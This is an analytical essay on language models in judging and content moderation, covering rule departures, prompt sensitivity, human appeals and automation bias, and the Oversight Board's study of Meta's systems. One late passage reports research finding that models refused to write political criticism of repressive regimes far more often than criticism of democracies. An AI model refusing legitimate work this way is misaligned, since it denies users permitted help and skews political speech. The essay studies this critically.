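Posner and Saran see judges' departures from the law as a strength. In a passage that Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes approvingly, they argue that judges can set rules aside when following them would lead to bad results. They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students. On this view, departures limit the harm from flaws that no legislature could keep out of its laws.

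Their own experiment only weakly supports this view. A likeable defendant is no less guilty of a war crime than an unpleasant one. Aristotle's equitable judge corrects the law by asking what the lawmaker would have wanted in that case, and it is hard to imagine a lawmaker wanting a conviction to depend on how likeable the defendant is. Judges may also be better than students at most of a judge's work but worse at ignoring an irrelevant fact.

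Others interpret the departures as noise and bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences that models and judges would impose, using the judges' average as a stand-in for the unknown correct sentence. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, but this is easy to achieve. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and nine years, which average five. A model that gives five and a half years is closer to the average than any of them, even if all three are too harsh. The comparison shows that judges' sentences vary, but not whether the judge who chose two years had noticed something that the others missed.

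A better test would change one fact at a time to find which ones lead people to depart from the rule. Researchers could show reviewers two posts containing the same slur, one of which condemns the word, and then separately vary something irrelevant, such as the author's follower count. Reviewers who spare the post that condemns the slur are responding to the rule's purpose, while those who spare the popular author are showing favouritism. The war crimes experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was but not whether following precedent would defeat the precedent's purpose, so its results cannot show whether judges who depart from precedent are using good judgment or are biased.

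The company could also check whether reviewers who work separately depart from the rule on the same posts. If they do, that would suggest a shared reason rather than random error. The shared reason could be a prejudice, so someone must also examine why they departed from the rule. The company could show the departures to the policy's drafters and to people from the affected groups, without revealing which reviewers made them, and ask whether each one was justified.

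If all mistakes count equally, departing from a rule reduces the number of wrong results only when more than half of the departures are justified, because each justified departure removes one wrong result and each unjustified one adds one. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result for 20 posts in 1,000. Hurried reviewers depart from it 50 times and are right 15 times. They leave 5 wrong results uncorrected and add 35, for a total of 40, twice as many as if they had always followed the rule. Specialists depart from it 18 times and are right in the same 15 cases, so they leave 5 wrong results and add 3, for a total of 8. This is consistent with Schauer's defence of rules, which depends on how often people misjudge when to set a rule aside.

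### When the meaning of the text is unclear

The law had a clear answer in the choice-of-law experiment, at least under the rule, but contested posts often depend on words whose meaning is in dispute. Some American judges have begun asking language models about such words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He suggested that models could help judges find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, because the models learn from so much everyday language.

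Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that this only makes the judge's choices harder to see. To apply the rule against vehicles in the park that Hart and Fuller debated, a judge could ask a model what percentage of the public would call a baby stroller a vehicle. Pruss and Allen are willing to assume that the estimate would be accurate, but the judge has still chosen which word to ask about and how much of the context to include. More importantly, whether the park should exclude strollers depends partly on the rule's purpose, which is a question about values as well as language. Even a perfect estimate of what people think a word means is not a democratic decision about what the law should require.

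The argument about democracy is weaker on a platform, since users do not elect the people who write its policy. The other objections apply fully when a company leaves a model to decide whether a post uses a slur "in an empowering way".

The model's answer may also depend on how the company phrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 disputes about insurance contracts. One dispute was whether a satellite navigation device damaged in a crash is a car "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or reversing the order of two options. These small changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers also matched those of 1,338 people only moderately at best.

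Fourteen of the 15 models can be downloaded by anyone, and the other was GPT-4, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. But Carissa Chen also found instability in commercial models in a separate study. Harvard Law School reports that she sent more than 800,000 queries to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' answers changed over time, and an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour, affected whether they called a tomato a vegetable. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

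These findings seem to conflict with GPT-5's perfect record, but that record comes from a single question of law with an answer that lawyers can work out, while the unstable answers concern words with doubtful meanings. Models may therefore apply clear text rigidly and unclear text inconsistently, although no single study here tested the same models on both kinds of question. A platform needs nearly the opposite. Someone should be able to depart from clear text when the result is unjust, and similar posts should at least get similar results when the text is unclear.

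A company can reduce the second problem by phrasing the question the same way for every post. Users could not then exploit the phrasing, but some decisions would still depend on it for no good reason. The company could look for those cases by varying the question on a sample of posts, much as CoPE's makers varied the wording of their policies.

### Telling a model what the rule is for

Automated decisions don't have to be as rigid as a word list. A company can tell a language model why it bans nude pictures of children, and ask whether removing a particular photograph would serve that purpose. It could also have the model consider newsworthiness before every removal, which Meta's specialists could never do by hand. Someone who posted a picture like Ut's would then not need a prime minister's help to have its newsworthiness considered.

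The instructions would have to be precise, because asking a model to be fair could replace the policy with the model's own standard of fairness. Katz and Zamir's models disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. A company would do better to state the rule's purpose, specify how strongly a post must conflict with it before the model may set the rule aside, and give examples. It would then have to test the results, because a model may identify the purpose correctly and still misjudge the post, as sometimes happened with LEDGER's clause on reclaimed slurs.

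Every such instruction also gives up some of the predictability for which Willner and others praise uniform rules. The company can limit the loss by letting the model use a rule's purpose to keep a post up but never to remove one that the text allows. People could then still rely on the text to know what is safe to post. But the model would have to leave up any insult that the drafters had not foreseen, which would not help the people it targets. And a photographer with a picture of a wounded, naked child would have to guess how the model would weigh the importance of the war against the child's privacy. Under Facebook's old rule, she would at least have known that the company would take the picture down.

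## What an appeal to a human adds

A common compromise is to let a model make the first decision and have a person hear any appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires roughly this, and Meta has promised it for disabled accounts. For a single removed post, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states only that the user can still appeal, not whether a person will hear the appeal.

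That omission matters because platforms can automate appeals too. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied people, including activists, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users, who had used automated appeals to try to recover posts or accounts. It found loopholes that made discrimination possible. A human reviewer might correct more of the model's mistakes, supervise the model, or make users more willing to accept its decisions.

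### Correcting mistakes

Platforms reverse many of their decisions when users appeal. In February 2026, two years after the Digital Services Act took full effect, the European Commission reported that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). These decisions included account suspensions and reduced visibility as well as removals.

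Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff were able to review the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. They overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech (45%) and 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users said was hate speech.

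The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned, is a poor measure of how often a platform makes mistakes, because few users appeal and those who do are not typical. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 5%. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1% of the others do, the platform receives 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. Reviewers who make no mistakes will reverse 34% of the appealed decisions. If 3% of the users whose posts were rightly removed appeal instead of 1%, the reversal rate falls to 15%, although the error rate is still 5%.

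The reversal rate also depends on the reviewers. In the first version of the example, reviewers who missed half of the wrongful removals would reverse only 17% of the decisions. A company could therefore report a low rate because its model is good or because its reviewers repeat the model's errors.

The Appeals Centre's figures have similar problems. About half of the complaints it reviewed about posts that platforms had left up came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, which presumably chose posts they expected to win on. In another 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those cases would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but default decisions don't show whether the platforms were right. To estimate its error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample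 of its decisions, including those nobody contested.

Winning an appeal does not always help the user, either. The Centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and its decisions do not bind the platforms. It sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' complaints and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

A platform may restore posts on appeal without fixing the error that removed them. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* describes a cartoon that Meta had wrongly added to a database of forbidden images, which its software used to find and remove copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case, so its software could keep removing posts that its reviewers would have restored.

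Some mistakes do not need a person to correct them. Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether language models could tell prohibited speech from posts that mention it to argue against it. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that the models typically failed in at least 15–20% of cases but did substantially better when told to reason step by step. A platform could use this slower, step-by-step check on every appeal.

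A human reviewer is most useful for catching mistakes that another run of the model would repeat. If the model has never learned how a small community uses a word, more reasoning will probably not help, but someone who speaks the community's dialect may see the error at once. This is a reason to choose reviewers by what they know.

### Supervising the model

Regulators often hope that people will also guard against a system's faults. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws and policy documents based on this hope. Some forbid or restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, while others stress the official's discretion or call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require.

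Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Training people and telling them to check the system does not remove this bias. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were.

People also override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges have frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. But Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many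 of their system's errors.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results, and can blame that person when something goes wrong, even though the officials chose the system and the person had little power over it. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

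*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If that holds for moderation, human review could make decisions worse when hurried contractors handle routine appeals, and better when someone who speaks the local slang handles a dispute about it.

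Most of Green's examples concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A moderator who hears an appeal is in a somewhat better position, because she can read the post itself, knows that its author disputes the decision, and may have the author's explanation. But she may still defer to the software, as the reviewer in the appeal over the Argentine poem may have done.

A platform can reduce this deference by having reviewers see the full post and record their own decision before seeing the model's. It should also test whether reviewers catch errors, for instance by including known mistakes among the appeals. Otherwise Green's second argument applies, and the promise of a human appeal may mainly protect the company from criticism.

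Green also objects that a right to human intervention after the decision leaves the person already harmed by it to seek that intervention. Many people do not know about the right or lack the means to use it.

### Accepting the decision

An appeal to a human might still be worth having if it made people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. Researchers have tested this by asking people how legitimate they find different decision-makers, meaning whether they accept each one's authority.

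In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) used nine Facebook posts that people strongly disagreed about. Each of 93 American Facebook users saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers chose at random whether each decision kept or removed the post. Participants then rated each process on trust, fairness and three related measures.

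The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury on a 20-point range. The contractor scored between the experts and the algorithm, but the study was too small to reliably distinguish it from either, so having a human decide made no clear difference by itself. About half of the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but a third called it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it lacked human understanding.

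Participants' ratings depended much more on whether they agreed with the outcome than on who had decided it. Ratings were about 7.4 points higher when participants strongly agreed with the decision than when they strongly disagreed, four times the gap in ratings between experts and algorithms.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that they disagreed with a decision about whether to label content as harmfully misleading. On a seven-point scale of perceived legitimacy, panels of experts in the subject averaged 4.2. A computer algorithm scored 1.2 points lower, only slightly above a coin toss and the head of the social media company, which both scored 1.4 points below the experts.

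Respondents rated small juries of untrained people as less legitimate than experts but more legitimate than the algorithm. Juries gained legitimacy when they were larger, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case, and the best-designed ones scored about as well as experts. Republicans gave experts lower ratings than Democrats did, but still preferred experts to a basic jury.

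These participants judged brief descriptions, and the term "computer algorithm" does not suggest a system that can discuss a post and explain its decision. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School and colleagues tested language models more directly by having people play users whose post had been removed. Bernard reports that these participants, too, rated models below humans as moderators. However, the models increased trust when they explained a decision and helped the user understand the platform's policy and procedures. Bernard does not say how large either effect was.

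*Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the civil liberties group ECNL, reaches a similar view after reviewing more than 200 academic papers. ECNL thinks explaining decisions, sorting out complex cases and speeding up appeals are among the most promising uses of language models in moderation. On this view, a platform might do better to have a person decide the appeal and a model explain the result than to have a model decide and a person explain.

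People's behavior after a removal does not always match these ratings. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further removals, and less likely to withdraw, when a bot removed their content than when a human moderator did. Users withdrew most after a message from a shared "modteam" account, which does not name an individual moderator.

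This is a useful check on the surveys, but the researchers could not assign moderators at random. Bots may therefore handle more of the simple violations that people find easy to correct and do not take personally. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames, and most of these bots are probably much simpler than a language model.

None of these studies measures whether the platform treated anyone fairly. Participants in Pan and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to decisions they liked, although the researchers had picked the outcomes at random. A courteous reviewer who rejects every appeal might make users feel respected without considering what they say. A fluent explanation from a model could persuade someone to accept a mistaken removal. Conversely, a user may resent a model that read her post correctly and applied a reasonable policy.

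Feeling fairly treated still has some value, because people who accept a platform's authority have less reason to evade its rules. But a company should judge whether its appeals work by checking whether relevant information changes the result, not by surveying users' satisfaction. Under Meta's policy, for example, an author's explanation that a slur refers to herself should affect the decision regardless of how polite she is.

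### What the reviewer may change

How much a human appeal adds depends heavily on what the reviewer is allowed to do. In the simplest kind of appeal, a person applies the same written rule again. Appeals Centre Europe mainly does this, checking whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds.

Having a human apply Meta's policy again would have been enough to save the Arabic post, because the policy already allowed people to discuss and reclaim slurs. A reviewer who understood the caption could have restored the post without departing from the text. But two ordinary moderators heard appeals about it, and one restored it while the other upheld its removal. Applying the text again gives the author a hearing and a chance to correct a misreading, but it also brings back the noise that defenders of uniform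 decisions want to remove. It doesn't help someone whose post the policy actually forbids.

If Meta's policy had instead banned the listed words without exception, a model that applied it correctly would have removed the Arabic post, and a reviewer bound by the same policy would have had to agree. Only a reviewer with authority to depart from the policy could have restored it. An appeal to such a reviewer addresses the problem Aristotle raised, that general laws go wrong in particular cases. It also gives the post's author someone who is free to be persuaded, as Pasquale wants. The people who posted the napalm photograph would have benefited from this kind of appeal too.

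When reviewers are free to make exceptions, one might grant a request that another would refuse, and well-known users may find it easier to get an exception, as critics suspected in Facebook's early cases. An exception for one author also doesn't change the policy, so the model will remove the next post like hers. If the company recorded the reasons for each exception, it could see whether its reviewers treat similar appeals alike and which parts of the policy keep producing bad results.

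A panel can go further if its decisions lead the company to change the policy. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board judges Meta's decisions against the company's values and human rights commitments as well as its policies. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* counts more than 300 recommendations and says that Meta has implemented 75% of them. That is the Board's own count, and it does not show how much each change improved later decisions.

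The difference between the three kinds of appeal is largest when the policy itself is wrong. Suppose a model correctly applies a ban on a reclaimed word and removes friendly posts by 1,000 people, 50 of whom appeal. Reviewers who must apply the policy as written restore none of the posts. Reviewers who may depart from it might restore 40, but the posts of the 950 people who did not appeal stay down. If a panel hears one case and persuades the company to lift the ban, the company can run the model again and restore all 1,000 posts.

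This partly answers Tushnet's concern about who appeals. A language model makes such a panel more effective, since a company can apply a rule's new wording to every post without retraining thousands of moderators. For the same reason, a bad change would do more damage.

A ruling on appeal may only partly change how later posts are handled. Three years after the Board's ruling on the Arabic post, Meta was still removing positive uses of slurs that its policy allowed. Changing a written rule is not enough if the people or software applying it do not recognise the exception, so a panel also needs to check how similar posts are treated after its ruling.

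An expert panel does not fully answer the argument from democratic equality either, since its members do not represent users and hear only a tiny share of cases. Martel and colleagues' results suggest that a company could include a large, informed jury of users without losing much public acceptance. Such a jury would at least give some of the people subject to the policy a say in how it is interpreted.

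### The Oversight Board on language models

The Oversight Board has taken a cautiously favourable view of language models. In March 2026 its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's plans in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that its mistakes could be disastrous during a crisis.

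The co-chairs called for regular audits of actual performance, publication of Meta's test results, and independent oversight "regardless of whether content moderation is conducted by people or by artificial intelligence". They did not ask for a person to decide every appeal. Their position is close to Green's preference for supervising the institution over relying on a person to catch each error. The co-chairs were particularly worried that models would in effect decide what people may say without having human rights at their core.

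In July the Board published research on language models' refusals to write political criticism. The models refused more than twice as often when the request concerned a repressive regime as when it concerned a more democratic one, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The research was about generating text, so it does not show that the same models would wrongly remove such criticism, but it does give auditors a reason to check whether they would.

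The Oversight Board then began a study of moderation itself. Meta gave the Board early, confidential access to its new system for the study. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Board asks the public how companies should choose which cases go to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The Board promises a report with guidance for the whole industry.

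With this access, the Board could examine faults that no series of individual appeals would reveal. It could give the system many versions of the Arabic post, varying the dialect and the amount of explanation, and see which ones the system removes. But because the access is confidential, users and outside researchers can judge the Board's conclusions only if Meta lets it publish enough of the evidence.
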